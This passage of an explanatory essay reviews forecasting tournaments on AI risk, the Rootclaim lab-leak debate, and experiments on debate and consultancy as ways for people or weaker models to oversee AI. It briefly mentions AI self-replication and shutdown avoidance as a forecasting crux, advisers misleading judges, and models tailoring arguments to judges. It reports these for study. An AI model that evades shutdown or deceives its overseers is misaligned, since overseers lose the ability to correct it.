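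The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. These prizes are a better incentive than a prize for changing minds, because a forecaster gains nothing by persuading a teammate of something false. But they work only for questions that will be answered soon, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded. For distant questions, the organisers instead rewarded people who correctly predicted what other forecasters would say.

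Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill at prediction would bring the two groups closer to agreement. The participants exchanged millions of words, but the groups did not converge on most of the dangers they considered. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

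Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025 and found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. Their near-term accuracy therefore gives no clear reason to trust one group over the other on extinction. Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence about 2100, since someone who is good at predicting next year's events may still be bad at predicting those of the next 75 years.

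The tournament may have failed because people had too many questions to discuss any one properly. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore had 22 people spend about eight weeks on AI alone. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* divides them into a concerned group, all experts, and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

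| Group | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Both medians moved slightly towards the other group, but a gap of about 20 percentage points remained. The result counts against the idea that the groups disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. It doesn't show that longer discussion is useless in general, because FRI had chosen these people for their strong disagreement and no group of undecided people heard the same arguments.

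The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked the participants to look for *cruxes*, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk. A question about a dramatic event can be a bad crux. In an example from FRI's guide to its data, a forecaster called Eve puts the risk from AI at 3% and sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. The question is a bad crux for her because she would still put the risk at 3% if the attack happened.

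One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But judging by their own forecasts, learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only about one point of the 20-point gap. They mostly agreed about what the next few years would look like, so they could learn little from those years about who was right.

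They disagreed about the more distant future. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that people would respond to problems as they arose, and that wiping out humanity is very hard. They wanted strong evidence before accepting such an unusual prediction. The concerned group thought that systems much more capable than people would be dangerous by default, and that anyone who claimed otherwise had to prove it.

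The groups were much closer when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon a disaster might come and how complete it would be, which the figures of 20% and 0.12% alone would not have shown.

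### The Rootclaim debate

FRI's participants had no judge, but the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf wanted one for his debates. His project, Rootclaim, assigns probabilities to pieces of evidence and combines them with Bayes' theorem, and he offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions against anyone who would debate them. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus that causes COVID-19 probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer with no experience of debating, thought it had spread to people from animals at a market in the city, and took the bet.

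The blogger Scott Alexander, who was paid $1,000 to hold the two sides' money, describes the debate in detail in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*. Wilf and Miller jointly chose two judges, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology and an applied mathematician who had worked on viruses. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, which included checking the debaters' claims. The debate lasted about 15 hours, in three sessions on the early cases, the virus's genes and how to weigh the evidence as a whole. Both sides shared slides and answered written questions before each session, and the judges could question them during it. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the session on genes.

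The long format gave the debaters time to check each other's facts. Wilf mentioned 92 suspected cases from before the market outbreak, which would have suggested the virus was already spreading elsewhere. Miller replied that the World Health Organization had tested samples from these patients and found that none had had COVID-19. A listener who heard only Wilf would probably have remembered the 92 cases.

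Both judges decided for Miller in 2024. They explained themselves at length, one in about 10,000 words and the other in 30,000.

Before the debate, Miller had put his chance of winning each judge's verdict at 80%. If the verdicts were independent, he would lose both only 4% of the time (20% of 20%). But both judges heard the same debate, so his real risk of losing both was probably higher.

Alexander went from about 50% to 90% in favour of an animal origin. Another viewer who wrote about the debate began at 65% to 80% for a laboratory leak and finished below 10%. Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end Rootclaim had published a new analysis that gave a leak an even higher probability than its first one had. Miller didn't change his mind during the debate either. He had once been neutral or slightly favourable towards the leak theory, but abandoned it after doing his own research.

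Wilf had several explanations for losing. He said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone in the world, and afterwards he worried that Miller's memory and quickness had counted for too much. He proposed holding future debates in writing and having the judges share their thinking more often. Irving and Askell made a similar change after their lay judge misunderstood the question. Alexander supported both of Wilf's proposals but doubted that they would have changed the result.

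His other complaint was that the judging rewarded the side with the more extreme numbers. Miller argued that if the virus had leaked from a laboratory, there was only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the first known cases would appear at that market. Wilf says he could have claimed odds of a million to one against a particular feature of the virus evolving naturally, but used 20 to 1 to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning. Taken at face value, the two figures together favour Miller by 500 to 1. *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024) argues that judges who couldn't decide between the sides ended up with something like an average, which gave the more extreme figures an advantage.

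This is a real danger in any debate where one side admits uncertainty and the other doesn't, but it is less clear that it decided this debate. Both judges said their calculations only supplemented ordinary reasoning, and one doubted whether such a calculation was appropriate. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* says that Miller's most extreme calculation, which multiplied about twenty factors together, was entirely a joke at Rootclaim's expense.

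Putting numbers on the evidence did not produce agreement either. Astral Codex Ten compares six analyses, by Wilf, Miller, the two judges and two viewers. Their final odds differed by a factor of 10²³, or about ten million without Miller's. The judges and viewers all favoured the same answer, but even their odds differed by a factor of 50. The exercise did show the participants which evidence they disagreed about.

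The verdict can't be counted as a success for debate because nobody can check whether it was correct. Science-Based Medicine reported six years after the pandemic that scientists had consistently favoured an animal origin, while the intelligence agencies remained divided. Superforecasters who studied the question at about the time of the debate gave an animal origin a 75% chance, but they used the Rootclaim debate as one of their sources, so their estimate isn't a fully independent check.

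The people who changed their minds most had something to learn and no position to defend. The judges had relevant training, weeks to check what they heard and no financial stake in the answer, far more than most audiences have. Alexander thought the debate worked mainly because the judges were good, and he doubted that good judges could be found for every subject. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, any competent judge would already have made up his mind, and nobody should trust one who hadn't. Wilf also agreed to debate the safety of vaccines with the businessman Steve Kirsch for $500,000, but a year later they were still arguing about who should judge.

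## Human judges in tests of debate as oversight

Nobody could check the verdict in the Rootclaim debate. Researchers who test debate as a way to supervise AI systems avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers they know and keeping those answers from the judge.

### Debates about a text the judge has not read

The first results were discouraging. They came from two 2022 papers by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and people wrote the arguments. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate. Debaters with one turn each couldn't answer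 each other. A second turn let them reply, but judges still did no better. Both results are only weak evidence about longer debates.

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges, including 12 members of New York University's debating team and six members of the research team. They chose QuALITY questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader without a time limit got right. Each debate was between the right answer and a tempting wrong one.

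The debaters could read the whole story, about 28,000 characters long. In each turn they could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations so the judge could trust them. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to hear more. In consultancy, a single adviser had twice the space and defended the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also ran both methods with OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

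| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

A lead as large as the one with human debaters would arise by chance about 4% of the time. That figure assumes the sessions were independent, but the same few people judged many of them. The researchers also added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed over that time. The 10-point lead is therefore less certain than it would be if the researchers had randomly assigned sessions to the two methods from the start.

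GPT-4 probably made no difference because it argued badly. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

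Accuracy also doesn't show how unsure or overconfident judges were. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability she had given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who stopped at once would score −1 if she said "50%", but −6.6 if she was 99% sure of the wrong answer. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, slightly better than the score for an immediate "50%", but judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, even though they chose the right answer 74% of the time.

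In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues then tried stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The debates had three rounds, and software again marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers trained 30 people as judges. To avoid selecting people for knowing the answers, they kept 21 based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions.

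These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. People who had read the whole text had reached 89% on a wider set of hard questions, so debate brought judges most of the way to a reader's accuracy. Letting the judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which is surprising after Irving and Askell's trial, in which the lay judge misunderstood the question. Accuracy rose to 94% among the 65% of verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident.

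The best-known finding in Khan and colleagues' paper, that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts, comes from AI judges. They held a tournament between 20 versions of four language models, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The better a version was at winning, the larger its advantage when it argued for the right answer. When two copies of the same version debated, the judge was more accurate if that version was more persuasive. In consultancy, the judge was less accurate with more persuasive advisers, because they were especially good at defending wrong answers and nobody contradicted them. The human judges in the final test saw only the most persuasive debaters, so their results can't show whether the same trend holds for people. Michael and colleagues' results are consistent with it, since using skilled people instead of GPT-4 as debaters and consultants raised accuracy in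 debate and lowered it in consultancy.

### COVID-19 claims and sceptical judges

People rarely have firm opinions about a science fiction story they haven't read, so Rahman and colleagues tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people did have opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in debates and one side in consultancies, and could cite reference sources. Judges said whether they thought the claim was true before and after three rounds, and could ask questions between rounds. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

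| Judges' general view | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues instead emphasise the final gaps in accuracy between debate and consultancy, which were 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. Half of the mainstream gap arose because consultancy made those judges less accurate. The sceptics' gap was small enough to be due to chance.

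When mainstream judges began with the right answer and a lone adviser argued against it, they abandoned it 61% of the time, compared with 39% for sceptics. People who distrust official sources may also distrust an AI adviser, although the experiment did not test this. Debate protected the mainstream judges much better, as they switched from right to wrong in 9% of debates, compared with 23% of consultancies.

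This is good evidence that debate can help people who hold opinions on a subject, but weaker evidence that it can correct mistaken opinions. The sceptics began only 2 points less accurate than the mainstream judges on the claims being debated, so their general scepticism had apparently caused few errors for debate to correct. Most judges also took part in several sessions, and what they learnt from one debate could have influenced their answers in the next.

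### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues addressed both problems in October 2026. Each judge read a single debate or consultancy, and the questions made a false general belief much more damaging. They chose ten developments that few people know well, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. A judge who held the false general belief about a development would tend to choose the false statement in each pair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges could not look anything up.

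In the debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, the honest debater said that the Concorde had carried passengers from 1976 and that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights over its territory in 1973. The opponent replied that nobody can ban what doesn't exist, and that the government had only paid for research and then given up. A reader who had never heard of the Concorde could not check either account.

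The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 after removing those who rushed or failed an attention check. The study had five conditions. Judges in the last two rows below first read a debate alone, like the others, and then discussed it. Their figures show accuracy before the discussion.

| What judges read | Judges | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
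| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI systems | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

These groups add up to 493, though two of the sizes are inferred from the published percentages. The 16-point gain in the second row is the paper's main result, and it is the only one in the table that stayed statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Of the 23 judges in that group who changed their answers, 19 moved from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, 16 moved towards the right answer and 18 away from it.

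But the judges in the second row started well below chance and finished only a little above it. If 92 people answered by tossing coins, they would get 53 or more right, as these judges did, about 9% of the time. The judges' final accuracy was also close to that of the other debate groups, so they gained more mainly because they started lower. Nobody had read anything before first answering, so some of that low start may have been bad luck. If many of the judges were guessing, an unlucky group would move back towards 50% on a second guess even without a debate. No group answered twice without reading anything, so we can't measure how much of the gain this explains.

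A fairer estimate combines the three groups whose judges answered the same question before and after a debate. Of these 324 people, 157 (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) were right after it. Fifty-eight switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but only by about 10 percentage points.

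By the same counts, about 35% of the judges who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 16% of those who started out right switched to the wrong one. At those rates, debate would raise a group's accuracy if fewer than about 69% of its members started out right, and lower it if more did.

Judges who began with a false general belief improved most, but in every condition they were still wrong more often than right at the end. In the second row of the table, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while that of judges with a true general belief rose from 62% to 70%. The judges with false beliefs also had far more room to improve, and none of the gains within these smaller groups was statistically significant by itself.

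The third row of the table shows whether judges could use what they had learnt to answer a different question. For example, a judge who learnt that the Concorde had existed might then correctly answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, almost the same as for judges who answered the question they had read about. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over. The evidence is weak, because the data are compatible with a difference between the two groups of anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, and 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

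Some of the questions are also open to dispute. The researchers took the true statements from sources such as NASA, but no subject experts checked them. One general belief they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, but whether this is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### Votes and discussion among the judges

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. After the experiment, they sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

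The weighted vote's 65.3% is the highest accuracy of any method with human judges in this experiment, but both kinds of vote come from the same people as before. Individual accuracy in these groups rose by 13 points, while the accuracy of the groups' votes rose by 19. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of three independent judges is right about 43% of the time if each judge is right 45% of the time, and about 62% of the time if each is right 58% of the time. Some of the larger gain therefore comes from voting having lowered accuracy before the debate. Weighting votes by confidence increased the number of correct groups by two out of 72, both before and after the debate.

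Confident judges were still right more often. Of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, compared with about 61% overall. Only about a quarter of the judges were that confident, so a supervisor who relied on them would need another way to settle the remaining questions.

Discussion did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. In another condition, each person talked with two AI systems, one arguing for each answer, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Discussion had helped Navajas and colleagues' groups, but their members had different knowledge to share. Judges who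 have all read the same debate on an unfamiliar subject may have little to tell each other.

### The same debates with AI judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges and collected more than 75,000 decisions. The table shows results for six of the models when given no instruction about what to believe.

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
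| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker AI models do not. That is true of most of these models, but five of the six still scored far higher than the human judges after the debate. The facts were probably in those models' training data, so the debate could raise their scores only slightly but could lower them more.

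The researchers told half of the AI judges to hold the false general belief and half to hold the true one. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Both shifts were towards the assigned belief, but they were small enough to be chance. Consultancy, in which a single adviser argues without an opponent, had a clear effect in the opposite direction. It lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raised it from 11% to 21% with the false one. The lone adviser seems to have moved Claude towards whichever side it defended, while a debate gave Claude an argument it could use to keep its assigned belief.

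Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50% to 60% overall, and from 4% to 20% when assigned the false belief. These results are hard to interpret as evidence about beliefs, because the instructions asked the model both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave good reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may only be following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

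AI judges that discussed the debate tended to give in to the majority. In panels of seven copies of Claude, judges in the minority who were right switched to the wrong answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges switched from right to wrong 11.1% of the time and from wrong to right 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different demographic profile, so either the mix of models or the profiles could explain the result. Increasing the panels from three to seven judges did not reliably help.

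### Missing evidence or better reasoning

Debate could make judges more accurate by giving them facts they lacked, or by helping them reason about what they already know. If it helps mainly by providing facts, it will help a person supervise an AI system that has read more than she has, but may do little to help her supervise one that reasons better than she does.

The largest gains came from experiments where the judge could not see the text but the debaters could show her genuine passages from it. Khan and colleagues tested how much those passages mattered by having GPT-4 Turbo judge three kinds of debate. It did best when the debaters could only quote, worse when they could quote and argue, and worst when they could only argue. Arguments therefore helped the dishonest side more than the honest one, at least with that judge. Human judges most often got a debate wrong because the honest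 debater had made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right more often after debates than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues without an opponent. This was true even though the human debaters revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for the advisers. In about half of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote. The researchers also suggest that judges of debates could believe a claim without seeing evidence for it if the opponent had a chance to refute it and didn't. Judges can't make that inference in consultancy, because there is no opponent.

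The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment saw no verified passages, so their gain of about 10 points must have come from unverified claims and the exchange between the debaters. But these claims contained facts that most readers did not know, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations either. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their results with AI judges fit that account, as does Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' finding that debate gave AI judges little consistent benefit when nothing was hidden from them.

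Judges can also respond to things other than evidence or reasoning. In an experiment with 369 participants, Liu and colleagues found that presentation unrelated to the evidence shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points.

Missing evidence is the better-supported explanation so far, but partly because these experiments were designed to limit the evidence judges could see. To test whether debate improves people's reasoning, researchers would have to let judges read everything the debaters can read and see whether debate still helps. To isolate the value of rebuttals, they could compare debate with double consultancy, which has no rebuttals. None of the four experiments since 2023 that compared debate with consultancy using human judges ran either test.

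### Whether consultancy is too easy to beat

All four experiments used consultancy with assigned answers, in which a judge who always trusts the adviser is right 50% of the time. As Recchia and colleagues object, the same policy would do much better with a real AI system that is usually right.

The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Judges were right 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, consultancy would have matched debate's 70% accuracy once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. A similar calculation for human debaters and the science fiction stories gives a threshold of about 86%. Judges would probably trust a better adviser more, which would change both thresholds.

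In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people would have done far better by asking Claude Sonnet 4 and believing its answer than by reading a debate and deciding for themselves. Sonnet 4, which the researchers chose as a weaker judge, got 85% of the questions right without help. They did not report how many Claude Opus 4.5 could answer by itself.

Recchia and colleagues ran a pilot experiment that compared people who had a model's help with the model alone. They gave 192 people difficult questions from law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The participants could chat with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and half of them also saw an argument for each of the two answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only chat with it were right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse, and people who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, which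 was not clearly different from the model's score. Each side had only one turn and no chance to reply, so the experiment can't show that people judging a full debate would also fail to beat the model.

Recchia and colleagues' reanalysis of an older experiment shows how deference to a model can look like oversight. Bowman and colleagues had reported in 2022 that people working with a language model answered exam questions better than either people or the model alone. In the reanalysis, people who got a question right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got it wrong, and those who exchanged none did best. This pattern could arise if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. They could then do better than either people or the model alone without detecting any of the model's errors.

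That is also the best defence of the original comparison. Deferring to a system that is right 85% of the time gives 85% accuracy only while the system is trying to answer correctly. If it starts to mislead its supervisor and she defers to it, she will believe every falsehood, and training on her verdicts would reward the system for lying. Consultancy with assigned answers tests how well people resist an adviser who is trying to deceive them, and debate did better on that test with human debaters and in several experiments with AI debaters. Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its answer, tests whether debate is worth the effort when the adviser is mostly honest.

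Even with time to check a model's answers, people may find it hard to do better than they would by deferring to it. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues showed 106 freelancers answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The suggestions gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers did not test whether an opponent pointing out the errors would have prevented this.

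## AI judges and trained debaters in tests of debate as oversight

Researchers have turned to AI judges because a person takes several minutes to judge a debate, and training a system to debate can require many thousands of verdicts. They usually choose a smaller or older model than the debaters as the judge, to imitate a person supervising a more capable system.

Irving and colleagues ran a first test of this kind in their 2018 paper. Language models were still too weak to debate, as Quanta Magazine notes, so the debates were about handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters, who saw the whole image, each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. With six pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits without a debate and 88.9% with one. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The debaters could not fake a pixel,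 just as the buyer and seller in the economists' model could not forge a survey. The test showed that debaters can pick out useful evidence for a judge that sees very little, but neither had to refute an argument.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested written debates on a much wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy with assigned answers. But debate beat having the judge answer directly mainly on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. When the judge could see everything, the results were mixed. The study left open whether an opponent can help a judge who lacks skill rather than information.

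### A critic for a judge who can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when it can. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer can check. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and both then had two turns to argue. A weaker model read everything and decided whether the solution was right. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

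They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that accepts everything does badly on this measure, as it does on the Matthews correlation coefficient. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, it scores only 38 out of 100. The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing of debaters and judge, and the last column gives the share of correct debate verdicts in which the judge had done some checking of its own.

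| Debaters and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Debate without rebuttals | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61.5 | 77.3 | 76.1 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | Logic | 76.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 69.2 | 83.3 | 84.6 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 77.7 | 79.1 | 77.3 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 74.1 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 53% |

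Debate helped by 14 to 16 points in the top three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen models shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted. This is the more useful kind for training, because a judge that accepts a wrong solution rewards the reasoning that produced it.

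Elasky and colleagues identified two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but in the two pairings where debate failed, the judge alone was about as good at checking as the critic. Second, the judge must check what the critic says. The gpt-oss judge did some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after debate, where it tended to summarise what the two sides had said.

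This is only a reasonable hypothesis, because it rests on five pairings. Both conditions held in the successful pairings and neither held in the others, so the data can't show which one matters. The two failed pairings also used the less capable models, and general ability may explain both conditions.

A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), also raises doubts about how much the judges' checking achieved. For the larger Qwen models on programming, the judges' *recall* (the share of cases of a given kind that they classified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems, so some of this drop would occur even if the judges did not defer to the critic. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without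 checking it.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A supervisor could therefore have done about as well by accepting the critic's verdict. Recchia and colleagues raised the same objection about human judges. A judge is worth having if it can resist a misleading critic, but the experiment barely tests this because the critics were free to agree with the proposer and gained nothing by winning. One reader of the update objected that the method was helping an AI system grade answers, not adversarial debate.

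The same reader worried that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject about equally often, so Elasky and colleagues published plain accuracy. On that measure, debate's lead over consultancy in the three successful pairings fell to between 8 and 11 points, which is still too large to be chance.

The update added mathematics problems. With the gpt-oss models, debate scored 74.6, above consultancy's 68.2 but slightly below the 75.0 the judge scored when it read the solution and heard no argument. The proposer's speeches had persuaded the judge to accept wrong solutions, and the critic only reversed that effect. With the smallest Qwen judge, debate scored 57.5, five points below the same judge's score with no argument.

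Rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings. Judges gave the same verdict with and without them 94% to 99% of the time. In theory, debaters need several turns to narrow a dispute to something the judge can check, but a critic of a short program can name an input that breaks it in the first turn. Rebuttals might still help on problems too long for a critic to settle in one turn, which this result can't rule out. On problems of this size, a single critique seems to give the same benefit in fewer turns.

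### Larger gaps in ability

A critic is more likely to have an advantage over the judge if the critic is much more capable, but a much more capable system is also harder for the judge to supervise. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a game between a weaker and a stronger system, and measured how success in four such games depends on general ability. They expressed ability in Elo points, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven.

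At a gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate for oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, a game of hidden roles, 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. These rates fell further as the supervised system became stronger. The games are different tasks, so debate's lead may only mean that its task was easier for the supervisor. Even at the best rate, supervision would fail about half the time, and that rate comes from curves fitted to today's models, which may not describe future ones.

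### The debaters' own views and the order of speaking

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) examined how AI debaters make that choice. They used 145 questions of morality and opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They first asked four models each question repeatedly and in different words, and kept only the questions to which every model gave consistent answers. They treated those answers as the models' own views.

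When given a description of a judge likely to hold the opposite view, the models often chose to defend the judge's view instead of their own, but they rarely switched without a description. The answer a debater defends is therefore weak evidence of the answer it would give if it had no one to persuade.

The models then debated each other before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, which Carro and colleagues take as evidence that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge's own views might also explain the result. In about 85% of its verdicts, the judge gave the same answer to a question whoever was arguing. If the debaters usually shared the judge's views, a model that argued for its own view would win more often without arguing any better. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure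 accuracy.

Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared single arguments from these debates without being told which side the writer had favoured. It judged arguments that a model had written against that model's own view to be better, clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending an unfamiliar position may produce more elaborate arguments. Rewarding the best-written argument in training could favour a different debater from rewarding the winner.

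When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker could answer a point in the same round and also had the last word. By Kovařík and Carey's test, a debate whose result depends heavily on the order of speaking is probably a poor guide to the truth. Organisers can avoid this problem by having both sides write each turn at the same time, but not if one debater's job is to criticise what the other has written.

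### Discussion without a judge

When models discuss a question, they read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree or take a vote. They are usually about equally capable, so none has to explain anything to a weaker party. They aren't rewarded for exposing each other's errors, and they may agree because they all made the same mistake.

The natural comparison for such a discussion is a vote. Three models that talk for three rounds produce nine responses, which takes about as much computation as asking for nine independent answers and choosing the most common one. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that discussion was no better than a majority vote on reasoning problems when both used the same number of responses, according to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. A discussion can spread a good argument, but it also makes the answers less independent. For example, when AI judges discussed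 a debate in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, correct members of a panel gave in to a mistaken majority.

*MADA-RL* (2026) describes a way to make critics in such discussions more useful. Training rewards a critic most for being right when the models that answered first were mostly wrong. The main part of the reward starts with the critic's score, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, subtracts the share of first answers that were right, and doubles the result. A correct critic gets 0.5 if three out of four first answers were right but 1.5 if only one was, so it gains little by merely agreeing with a correct majority. However, calculating this reward requires the true answers, and debate before a judge is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

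### Training on the judge's verdicts

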